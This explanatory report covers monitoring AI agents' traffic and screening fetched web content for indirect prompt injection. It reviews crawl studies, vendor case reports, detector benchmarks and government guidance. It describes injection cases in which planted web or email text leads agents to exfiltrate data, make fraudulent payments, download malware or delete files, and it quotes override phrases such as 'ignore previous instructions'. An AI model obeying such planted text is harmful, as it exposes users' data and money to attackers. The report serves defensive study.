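# Monitoring traffic between AI systems and outside networks: malicious content and the origin of what they read

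## What passes between an AI system and outside networks, and where can it be observed?

AI systems built on large language models now fetch web pages, query databases, send email and run code for their users. Each of these actions moves data across the edge of a device or an organisation. Text written by strangers comes in, and requests go out, some carrying private data. Monitoring this traffic means recording it somewhere along its route and checking the record for hostile incoming content and for outgoing data that should have stayed inside.

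Companies have monitored ordinary web traffic this way for decades, mostly looking for malicious software and connections to known bad addresses. Monitoring is harder for AI systems because a paragraph of plain English can change what they do next, even if it contains no malicious code and a browser can display it safely.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it also fetch, run and send things. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a study of how companies can find agents that employees run without approval. It counts a program as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser.

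The agent program sends text to the model, which returns either an answer or a *tool call*, a structured request such as "fetch this address". The program carries out any tool call, adds the reply to the end of the text and sends all of it back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces an answer. Summarising a page takes two rounds, but a long programming task can take hundreds.

A model's *context window* is all the text it reads at one step. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and everything the tools have returned so far. The model receives all of this as one sequence. Developers can label the parts and train a model to rank the user's instructions above fetched text, but that ranking is a learned tendency and some planted text gets past it. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by planting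 instructions in content that an AI system will read, to change what the system does. One example comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together in May 2026. An attacker hides a prompt in a phishing email, and an agent that sorts the recipient's mail reads it and downloads malware.

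Developers used to write each tool for one agent program. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, gave tools a common format. An MCP server is a program that offers tools; an agent connects to it, receives a list of its tools with descriptions, and sends calls in a fixed structure. Many MCP servers run on the user's machine with the user's permissions. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which "action" tools, those that change something in the world, rose from 27% to 65% of usage in little more than a year, so a growing part of the traffic consists of agents taking actions rather than looking things up.

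*TLS*, the encryption that protects most web traffic, hides the content of a connection from anyone along the route and uses a certificate to authenticate the server. Observers can still see *traffic metadata*: addresses, packet sizes, directions and timing. They can usually also see the server's name in the first message of the connection, though a newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides it.

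TLS authenticates the server but not the text it sends. An anonymous visitor's comment on a news site reaches the agent over the same authenticated connection as the article above it. *Content provenance* is a record of where content came from, who made it and what has changed since. An agent can't rely on that record if it is missing or forged, or if it correctly identifies a source that an attacker has taken over. Publishers can attach signed statements of origin to a file (*content credentials*, under the C2PA standard), and an AI system can tag data internally according to whether it trusts the source (*origin labels*). Most web text that agents read today carries neither.

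### One run, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an agent on her work laptop to summarise a page on a news site. The agent program runs on the laptop, while the model runs on an AI provider's servers.

1. **Name lookup.** The laptop asks the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses, for the address of the model provider.
2. **First model call.** The agent program opens a TLS connection to the provider and sends the context window: the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the request.
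3. **Tool call.** The model's output is a request to fetch the page. The agent program either does this itself or passes the request to an MCP server.
4. **Page fetch.** The laptop looks up the news site's name, opens a second TLS connection and downloads the page.
5. **Second model call.** The program adds the text of the page to the context window and sends the longer version to the provider.
6. **Answer.** The model's output is a summary, and the program displays it.

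The text of the page therefore crosses the company's boundary twice, first coming in from the news site and then going out to the provider. An observer who misses it the first time can still see it the second time if they can read the connection.

An attacker could post a comment containing instructions under the article. If the attack works, step 6 produces another tool call instead of the summary. The call might request a web address on the attacker's server that includes lines from the employee's email. This is *exfiltration*, which means sending data to an outside party without authorisation. An outside observer would see one more name lookup and one more TLS connection, much like those in step 4.

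### What each observation point records

An *observation point* is a place where someone can record the traffic. The run above has six main ones, which differ mostly in how much of the text they capture.

| Observation point | Page fetch | Model calls | Blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network flow records | The site's numerical address, the time and the number of bytes | The same for the provider | No page addresses and no text; unrelated sites can share a numerical address |
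| DNS logs | The site's name and the time of the lookup | The provider's name, or a reseller's | Everything after the lookup; repeat visits that the laptop answers from its own cache |
| Decrypting proxy | The full page address and the text | The whole context window and the model's output | Programs that reject the proxy's certificate; laptops away from the company network; anything that stays on the device |
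| Tool gateway | The tool call, its arguments and the reply | Nothing | Tools that the agent program runs without the gateway; what a remote tool does after it receives a call |
| User's device | Which program opened the connection and for which user; the text, if the agent keeps a log | The same | Agents in virtual machines or in the cloud; short runs between two scans |
| Provider's servers | The text of the page, once it arrives in step 5 | Everything the model read and wrote | The route by which the page arrived; what local tools did beyond the replies they returned |

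Flow records and DNS logs are cheap, and most companies already keep them. They show which destination a system contacted but little about what happened there, and with AI systems it can even be hard to establish that the destination is an AI service. Canale and Soulis describe several routes from an agent to a model. Aggregators resell hundreds of models through a single address. A relay can re-offer a provider's service under any name, and most agent programs can switch routes with a single setting. Calls to a model running on the laptop itself produce no outside traffic, so only the page fetch is visible on the network.

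A decrypting proxy reads encrypted traffic with the company's consent. The company installs its own certificate authority on its machines. The proxy then presents a substitute certificate for the news site, terminates the laptop's encrypted session, reads the content and opens a second session to the real site. It is the only network point where the text can be read. It also collects everything that employees and agents send, including passwords, in one place, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

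A tool gateway is a program that relays calls between the agent and its tools. Its records are easier to use than a proxy's because each entry already includes the tool the agent called, the arguments, and the result. Network monitoring can't capture calls to many local tools. Under one of MCP's two standard transports, the agent starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly, so nothing reaches a network unless the tool itself contacts one.

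On the device, an observer can connect traffic to a particular program and user. Canale and Soulis built a Windows detector and ran it five times on a test bench of 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. They compared it with two rules based on behaviour alone. One flags any interpreter (a program that runs scripts) that holds an encrypted web connection while a command line runs beneath it, and the other is a broader variant. Both rules flagged every "behavioural twin" on the bench, which is the same script as an agent, with the same connection pattern, but connects to a service with no AI in it. Rules based only on behaviour cannot distinguish programs that behave identically. Canale and Soulis's detector, which also checks which service is at the other end, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

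The bench was small and ran on one workstation, and the paper states that it cannot rank detectors. It also tested whether an agent is present, which is easier to detect than whether someone is attacking it. The limits it measured are probably more useful. When a provider shares a content-delivery network with other sites, the detector can attribute a connection only while the laptop's DNS cache holds the provider's name, which is between one and five minutes. The detector found an agent that worked intermittently in about one scan in three, and it missed all agents inside a Linux environment on the same Windows machine.

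The provider's servers hold the most complete record of what the model read and wrote, but their record of everything else is second-hand. For example, if a local tool fetched a page through a chain of redirects, the provider receives the final text and whatever address the tool reported.

### When the agent runs in the provider's cloud

The examples so far assume that the agent program runs on the laptop, but many agents now run on the provider's machines. In that case, the laptop sends one request to the provider and later receives one answer. The lookup of the news site, the page fetch, the tool calls and any exfiltration happen between the provider's data centre and the rest of the internet. The company's flow records contain a single connection to an approved service, and a decrypting proxy adds the wording of the request and the answer. If the agent sends the employee's files to a stranger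 from the cloud, the company's equipment will not record it.

Canale and Soulis give the example of GitHub's cloud coding agent, which edits files and runs tests on remote machines and leaves no trace on the user's laptop. They put such agents outside the scope of their detector and leave them to network and cloud controls. Network controls at the company's edge do not help much because the agent runs elsewhere, so monitoring depends on logs from the provider and from whatever services the agent used. A company that lets a cloud agent into its code repository can at least read the repository's access records.

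The provider may be unwilling or unable to share its logs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Several of the obstacles it lists apply here. Developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information, and logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure. Activity logs can contain personal data that the holder cannot legally share without consent, and promises of privacy to business customers can also block sharing. Participants also complained that there were no standards for monitoring across providers. A company that wants to see what its cloud agents fetch and send will mostly have to get that access written into its contract.

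### How to judge a detector

Recording traffic is only half of the work, since somebody or something then has to pick out the malicious cases. Three measures describe how well a detector does this. *Recall* is the share of malicious cases that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are really malicious, and it is the one that an analyst with a queue of alerts cares about. (Some studies also report *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious case above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing.)

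Precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are malicious:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all traffic that is malicious and flagged. The bottom line adds the share that is harmless and flagged.

In an invented example, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate scans 100,000 web pages, of which 100 contain an injection. It flags 90 of the malicious pages and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8%, so about eleven in twelve alerts are false. If one page in ten were malicious, the same detector would have a precision of about 91%.

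False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read so many pages. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, an agent that opens 50 harmless pages in one run has a 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, chance of triggering at least one false alarm. A system that stops at every alarm would needlessly interrupt about two in five such runs. A published recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate and an estimate of how common attacks are on the real web.

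### What public bodies ask for

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, is a companion to the general framework that the agency released in January 2023. One of its suggested actions, MP-2.2-002, is for organisations to observe and analyse how a generative AI system interacts with external networks, and to "identify any potential for negative externalities, particularly where content provenance might be compromised." The guidance is voluntary, and the action is a single sentence with no method, list of what to record or threshold.

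MP-2.2-002 is also less clearly about security than it sounds. NIST tagged it "Information Integrity", which here means the risk that generative AI makes it easier to produce and spread content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns. It does not have the separate "Information Security" tag. The appendix on provenance is mostly about telling synthetic media from authentic media, through methods such as watermarks and recorded metadata. So the original worry seems to have been about false content that passes through an AI system to the public. NIST did know about indirect prompt injection, the attack that now dominates the subject, since its reference list includes the 2023 paper on it by Greshake and colleagues. But reading MP-2.2-002 as an instruction to watch for hijacked agents goes beyond what NIST wrote. The extension is sensible, because an agent that acts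 on text of unknown origin can harm outsiders much more directly than a chatbot that repeats it. In the neighbouring action, MP-2.2-001, NIST asks organisations to document which upstream data sources a system relies on, and without such a list it is hard to know which connections are unexpected.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies is far more detailed. In the section on operating agents, the agencies tell operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including internal processes, and to log prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions and actions. One recommendation bears directly on the origin of what an agent reads. Operators should combine source checks with the agent's logs, so that they have a record of which tools it used and what information it retrieved. They should also run several independent monitoring systems, so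 that they can compare the agent's own reports with the system logs. Agents should have no write access to those logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The agencies also list "network egress", meaning traffic that leaves the organisation, among the actions that may justify a human approval step.

With third-party components, they worry about attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, and about tools that load new packages while running. They advise verifying where every component comes from, keeping a registry of trusted ones, restricting agents to an *allowlist* of specific tools and versions (everything not listed is blocked), and logging tool results in a form that people can read. Tool descriptions should follow a standard format without persuasive language, because models choose persuasively described tools more often.

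The agencies warn that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary, and that a compromised agent could use a tool to exfiltrate data quietly. They also note that full logs of long reasoning chains are huge and contain much repetition. Logging everything conflicts with the complaint that nobody can find the relevant information in the logs, and the agencies' answer, storage-efficient logging plus automated analysis, mostly restates the problem. They give no figures for what any of this monitoring catches. Their safest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which many organisations plainly do not follow.

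Later guidance relies more on restricting traffic than on interpreting it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, recommends a strict allowlist for an agent's network access where possible, with any remaining access going through a monitored gateway. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that US agencies must use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.) The document is for organisations that train or test very capable agents, and it covers agents that break their limits without being told to. Its definition of an incident excludes prompt injection, because the agent is then following someone's instructions, but the same gateway would record both. The three agencies also advise building controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, which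 matters for any observation point. RAND, an American research organisation, likewise lists automated blocking of suspicious inbound and outbound traffic among its controls for AI systems, along with tamper-evident logs of every input and output.

NIST's detailed work on agents is still in draft. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) sets out a preliminary profile that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. One of its three parts covers securing the components of AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) offers a draft vocabulary of attacks, which NIST (2026) describes as focused on agents and has opened for comment until 18 December. The most concrete project is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which will adapt its catalogue of security controls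 to five kinds of AI use, with separate sets for single agents and for groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, the set for predictive AI was the only one for which NIST had posted even an outline.

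## How much hostile content do AI systems meet on the web?

Very few public web pages contain instructions aimed at AI systems. In the largest count so far, the rate was about one page in 124,000, and most of the instructions were to produce nonsense or leave the site's content alone. Security companies have also found criminal examples on live sites. But a crawl of public pages misses email, shared documents and anything a server shows only to AI agents. Nobody has published how often a working agent encounters such instructions.

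### The largest count

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half held 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, sites). Running a detection model over that many pages would have cost too much, so they compiled 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, and searched for all of them in one pass.

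A phrase search also finds tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. Two reviewers therefore grouped the matches by similar wording and position, and decided whether the text worked as an instruction to an AI system or only quoted one. They accepted every match in an HTTP header (information that a server sends before the page) as an injection, because there is no reason for standard headers to contain such phrases. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. Another 714 hosts had a matching phrase but no injection.

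The base rate is 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. The study's headline total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages is larger because it adds results from Censys and Shodan. These services scan the internet by numerical address, so they find servers that no web page links to. Khodayari and colleagues searched them only for pages that matched the phrases, so there is no total to divide by, and the extra pages don't belong in the base rate.

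The injections are also very concentrated. The 285 hosts average 34 injected pages each, and 54 templates account for 95% of injections. One template, an instruction to tell a story about some topic, appears on 1,463 pages across two hosts.

The table shows what the injections from all three sources were for. Some count under more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
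| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return a list of random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | 245 | If you are an AI, put a certain word in your reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
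| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal your hidden instructions |

Data theft is almost absent. The 13 cases were on ten pages, so even if all ten came from Common Crawl, they would make up one in 120 million of its pages. Site operators had placed about 81% of the Common Crawl injections. Visitors had added injections, for instance in comments, to 127 pages, or about one in nine million. The attack described earlier, in which a stranger posts instructions under a news article, is therefore among the rarest kinds in this data.

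Whether the rest is hostile depends on who is judging. A site owner who adds text to make scrapers return random numbers is defending their work, but a company whose agent wanted a summary would see the same text as sabotage. A monitoring team probably wants to know about all of these injections, though only the thefts and the destructive commands (157 injections) look like security incidents.

About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display. More than half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, and the rest of the 70% were in comments, metadata and structured data (labels that help search engines interpret a page). Site owners had hidden many others with styling, such as white text on a white background, which brings the invisible share to about 87%. If an agent program passes only the text of a page to the model, injections in headers never reach the model.

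### Criminal cases on live sites

Security companies search live sites and data from their own products for attacks, and much more of what they list looks criminal. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, published twelve cases in March 2026, including pages that told agents to send $5,000 through PayPal or to buy a pair of running shoes. It also described a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, which it had first reported in December 2025, that contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it.

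Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for building and hiding such text, including zero-size fonts, invisible characters and commands split across several parts of a page. This count doesn't show how common the techniques are. In 28.6% of Unit 42's detections, the text was meant to produce irrelevant output, and in 14.2% it was meant to destroy data. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of pages behind these shares, and its figure for attempts to get past AI content moderation is 9.5% in the body of its report but 5.5% in the chart. It rates severity by the attacker's apparent intent, so it classes a hidden instruction for an AI system to delete its database as critical, however unlikely the instruction is to work.

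Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found by searching live sites for four trigger phrases. They include a donation scam, a command to delete what looks like a backup directory, a page with instructions for AI systems to write a poem about corn, and a blog with instructions to put the word "cows" in every summary. One hidden comment is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani reads the label as cover for an attack, but the comment seems at least as likely to be a joke. Another page contains a demand for a secret key and an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, so it may be a puzzle.

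The clearest criminal intent appears in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which Zscaler, another security company, published in July 2026. It documents two campaigns. In the first, the attacker built a documentation page for a fake Python library and filled it with keywords so it would rank high when an agent searched for help with an error. Hidden text and structured data on the page presented a $3 licence key as the fix and included a payment link. The page also gave the option of paying about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. The same attacker had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites. In the second campaign, someone put a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address. Hidden text on the copy told models to rank it as the first source for searches about DeBank.

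These lists can't be added together because they overlap. Unit 42's list includes the site with the $5,000 PayPal instruction, which is also in Sewani's, and the running-shoe shop, which is also in Zscaler's. The lists don't conflict with the crawl, because the companies picked cases that showed a threat, while Khodayari and colleagues counted everything that matched. A few dozen serious frauds would hardly change a total of 9,676 pages.

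### Is the amount growing?

Google reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its researchers also used Common Crawl, in monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. They searched for well-known phrases, used Gemini to check whether each passage fitted its page, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI systems out. One site lured agents to a page that streams text endlessly. The few attempts at theft or destruction mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners.

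The 32% covers only the malicious category. Google did not publish the counts behind it or say whether it had counted pages or sites. These omissions matter because of the concentration described above. One owner can create hundreds of new cases in a day by adding a line to a site-wide template.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) shows a much steeper rise, with detections of longer malicious payloads increasing about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. The data come from the company's own AI security product, so the 1% is a share of the prompts that the product saw and can't be compared with a share of web pages. The report also uses length as a proxy for where a payload came from. Check Point reasons that long payloads are more typical of content that an AI system reads than of text that a user types, which is plausible, but users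 can also paste in long attacks.

Check Point made the claim more firmly as it repeated it. On its blog, the company called the rise "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine. *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a Check Point promotional page, has the headline that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold in three months.

A third data set shows no steady rise. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports injections collected from pages that a deployed browser agent had read. Several of the researchers work at the AI company Perplexity. They dated 13,500 distinct injections to the last quarter of 2025, 4,281 to the first quarter of 2026 and 7,437 to the second. The fall at the turn of the year overlaps with the months when Google saw an increase. These counts depend on how much the agent browsed and how the researchers sampled and screened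 the pages, so they don't refute Google's figure, but they make it hard to be confident about any trend.

Many of the injections are old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of their injected pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already had an injection then. This method can show how long the surviving injections had been there, but not whether the number of injections grew, because it misses every injection removed before October 2025.

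### What a working agent is likely to meet

An agent that opened 50 random pages from the archive in each run would meet an injected page in about one run in 2,500. Detection is very hard when injected pages are this rare. The detector in the earlier example had a precision of about 8% when one page in 1,000 was malicious. At the archive's rate of one in 124,000, only about one in 1,400 of its alerts would be real.

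Agents' exposure should be lower than the crawl figure, partly because they don't open pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains and a sharp increase beyond rank 100,000, and agents that follow search results presumably spend much of their time on well-known sites. An agent that never visits any of the 285 hosts will meet none of these injections. When the researchers reloaded the pages with injections in ordinary page elements in January 2026, about a third of those injections were gone.

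Other factors raise exposure and matter more for serious attacks. An attacker who wants an agent to read a page will try to place it where the agent will find it, as the fake Python page shows. Someone searching for that library may get the malicious page as the first result, however low the rate is across the whole web. Rates were raised for job listings, shopping and web hosting, even on some popular domains, and people give agents tasks in these areas. A server can also recognise an AI agent and show the injection only to it, so an ordinary crawler would save a clean page. The phrase list misses disguised wording, text inside images and most languages other than English. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound for these reasons.

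The study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to measuring real exposure. It covers pages the agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and the researchers added a daily sample of up to 3,000 pages that matched suspicious patterns. After they removed duplicates, about 1.09 million candidates remained. Three language models then voted twice on each page, and a page needed at least four of the six votes to count as an injection. This left 58,036 pages, or about 150 a day.

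The 58,036 pages are 5.3% of the candidates, which were already suspicious pages. The paper doesn't give the total number of pages the agent read, so we can't calculate a base rate from it. An unknown number of the 58,036 are mistakes. The judges were models, and when Chen and colleagues later tested one of them, GPT-5.5, as a detector on its own, it wrongly flagged about a fifth of clean pages. Requiring four votes must have removed many such errors, but with a million mostly harmless candidates, even a small remaining error rate would leave many pages wrongly flagged.

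The final benchmark contains 32,187 injections from live pages. Of these, 36% came from news sites and blogs, 17% from shared documents, 15% from forums and 2% from email. Shared documents and email are often private, so a public crawl contains little of either.

Data theft is also more common in the benchmark than in the crawl study. The benchmark has 6,887 injections that aim at exfiltration. It includes 6,488 injections from an older benchmark, but even if all of those aimed at exfiltration, at least 399 would have come from live pages. The crawl study found 13 in total. Labelling may explain part of the gap, but the gap fits the idea that people who want to steal data put their text where agents with access to data will read it.

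### From a planted instruction to a loss

An injection harms someone only if an agent reads it, the model follows it, and the agent has a tool that can do the damage. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns the first two conditions.

To test whether models follow injections, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different ones and gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, with a request for a summary. They checked all 5,200 outputs by hand. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, and it reached 8% for small models on plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows a passage was hidden, so the injection looks like part of the article. However, a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model, which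 partly explains the lower rate. None of the models had tools, and following an injection could mean something as harmless as answering in German.

Chen and colleagues gave seven agents with tools 1,024 tasks each, on pages containing injections from their benchmark. The injections' original wording succeeded in between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. Zscaler tested its payment scam on 26 models, using an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit. Four models paid, all of them older than today's leading models. The fake DeBank site fooled none of the 26 when the agent could compare it with the official site, and one model in each of two tests without the official site. These results come from a sandbox with no real money, although Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact".

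None of these measurements identifies a victim. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet in the Python campaign had received payments, but they were larger than the amount on the page, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. Human visitors could also see the page's payment options, so even a matching payment wouldn't prove that an agent had made it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of an injection fooling a deployed ad-checking system. Sewani concludes that a real-world action takes place in every one of his cases, but he names no agent that carried one out.

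Secondary accounts tend to lose this distinction. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary that attributes financial losses to the campaigns Zscaler reported. Zscaler's report contains no such finding.

The absence of known victims is weak evidence that there are none. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small sums to stay below fraud alerts and the spending limits of typical agents. Few people would notice a $3 charge for a software licence, and fewer would trace it to a web page their agent had read. A crawl can't show whether there were victims, because it records pages and not what agents did after reading them. That evidence would be in the logs of tool calls and payments, which the companies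 that run agents have mostly not published.

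## Can incoming content be screened before the model acts on it?

Incoming content can be screened before the model acts on it, but imperfectly. The best detectors find more than 90% of known injections, but they also flag about 1% or more of harmless pages. Injected pages are so rare on the public web that almost all alerts would be false. Attackers who can keep rewriting their text often get it past the detectors eventually.

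### Checking the address

Before an agent downloads a page, its program or the company's proxy can look up the address in a list of known malicious sites. Such *address reputation* services may also consider how new a domain is and whether its name imitates a well-known one. The lookup takes milliseconds because it doesn't read the page. Tests of injection detectors use page content, so they don't measure this method's recall or false positive rate.

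The main weakness of reputation lists is that attackers can write on sites with good reputations. Chen and colleagues built the BrowseSafe++ benchmark mostly from injections on pages that a browser agent had read, and 57% of the benchmark's injections are in shared documents, messages, or user-generated blocks such as comments. A company can't block a whole forum or mail service because of one malicious comment or message. They work better against sites that attackers run themselves, such as the fake copy of DeBank, but only after someone has noticed the attack.

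### Cloaking

A site can also hide malicious content from scanners by *cloaking*, which means serving different content to different visitors at the same address. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a server can read the User-Agent string, the name by which a program identifies itself in each request, and send AI agents a page that browsers never get. A server can also recognise the network addresses of security companies and send them a harmless page, or test whether the visitor runs JavaScript. A scanner that visits in advance then receives a clean page, as does a person who opens the address to check what the agent read.

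Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often popular sites treat AI agents differently. They could compare 4,705 sites from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains. Pages change between visits because of advertisements and rotating headlines, so they loaded each page three times as an ordinary Chrome browser and counted only differences larger than this natural variation. Without this correction, the comparison would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance. The corrected method found 97% of the differences they planted on test pages, and it flagged 0.9% of live sites when the supposed agent was really another Chrome visit.

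A program that called itself ChatGPT-User got the same page as the browser on 74% of sites, was refused on 21% and got a different page on 5%. Most of these differences had little to do with AI, since a made-up research bot also got different pages on 2.9% of sites. Only four sites sent AI agents text that was addressed to AI systems and absent from the browser's version. Three served documentation or a note for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored copy to the agents' version.

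Malicious cloaking therefore seems to be very rare on popular sites, but attackers would not normally set up there. The test visits also came from a university, a home connection and a data centre, so they would have missed a site that shows its injection only to an AI provider's published IP addresses.

The best protection is to screen the copy that the agent received. A check inside the agent program or on the provider's servers reads the same text as the model, so cloaking can't show it a different version. Chen, Chen and Karray also suggest that AI search services fetch each page a second time as a browser and flag text that appears only in their own copy. Their full method takes about a minute per page, which is too slow to run before every fetch, and with a single extra fetch, natural variation between copies becomes a problem again. An agent could instead identify itself as Chrome,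 which would defeat cloaking that relies on the agent's name. This removed 61% of the refusals in one of their tests, but it deceives site owners and makes agents harder to find in traffic logs.

### Finding hidden text

Once the page has arrived, a program can render it, work out which elements a person could see and extract the rest from the raw HTML. Chen, Chen and Karray count text as hidden if its style makes it fully transparent, gives it a font size of zero or places it off the screen. They also count comments in the code, image descriptions, metadata and invisible characters. Their list doesn't include white text on a white background, which was one of the tricks Khodayari and colleagues found in their crawl.

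Ordinary pages contain hidden text, such as collapsed menus, labels for screen readers and descriptions for search engines, so hidden text is not suspicious in itself. The comparison therefore produces passages for another detector to examine, and its false positive rate depends on that detector.

Its recall can't exceed the share of injections that are hidden, and estimates of that share differ widely. About 87% of the injections in the crawl were invisible to a visitor, but only about 8% of those in BrowseSafe++ are in hidden text, comments, attributes or similar places. Both figures are probably misleading. Many of the crawl's injections were in HTTP headers, which most agents never read. For BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues moved any injection that didn't appear in every version of a page, including a screenshot, which favours visible text.

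Some agents could delete all hidden text before the model reads the page. This would remove some useful descriptions, but nobody would have to judge each passage. The deletion has to happen before the page is converted to plain text. It should add little delay for a browser agent, which has already rendered the page, but a program that only downloads HTML would first have to start a browser.

### Classifiers and model judges

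Detecting visible injections requires a model that can interpret language. A trained *injection classifier* is usually a small model that scores text. Chen and colleagues trained one called BrowseSafe-Guard, with 0.8 billion parameters. It reads a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a few hundred words), scores each window, and flags the page if the highest score passes a threshold.

They trained it on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. Separately collected pages might differ in topic or layout, and a classifier could learn those differences instead. For an injected page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, training minimises

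loss = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here f is the classifier's score and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong classifications. Softplus is a smooth function that grows when its input is positive. The last term therefore penalises the classifier when the injected copy doesn't score at least m above the clean one, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

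A *model judge* is a general language model that reads a page and a detection policy, then returns a verdict. Chen and colleagues told their judges to prefer "safe" unless malicious intent was clear. The table compares some of these judges with the classifier on 9,175 pairs of pages. Its recall figures are calculated from the published false positive rates and either accuracy or F1, a score that combines recall and precision. Markdown is a simplified text format that many agents use instead of HTML.

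| Detector | Recall, HTML | False positives, HTML | Recall, Markdown | False positives, Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.4% | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 97.2% | 0.8% | 83.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% | 96.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% | 97.1% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | about 77% | 3.8% |
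| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8% | 66.9% | 94.5% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 11% | 1.4% | 16.0% | 6.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly matched the classifier's recall on HTML but also flagged two thirds of the clean pages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge a quarter to a third of the pages, including 18% of the clean HTML pages. An operator would have to decide whether a refusal counts as an alert.

The small classifier also costs much less, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. It takes between 80 and 215 milliseconds per page on one graphics processor. Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents* reports delays of 1.5 to 2.2 seconds per check for a hosted checking service. His demonstration agent read one planted instruction on GitHub, and its six checks added more than ten seconds in total. The delays are informative, but one attack is not enough to estimate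 a detection rate, and Matsuzaki works for Datadog, which sells the service.

The recall figures are probably higher than recall would be in real use, because the benchmark leaves out any attack that its panel of model judges missed. BrowseSafe-Guard was also trained on pages from the same production process as the test pages, while the judges received only a prompt.

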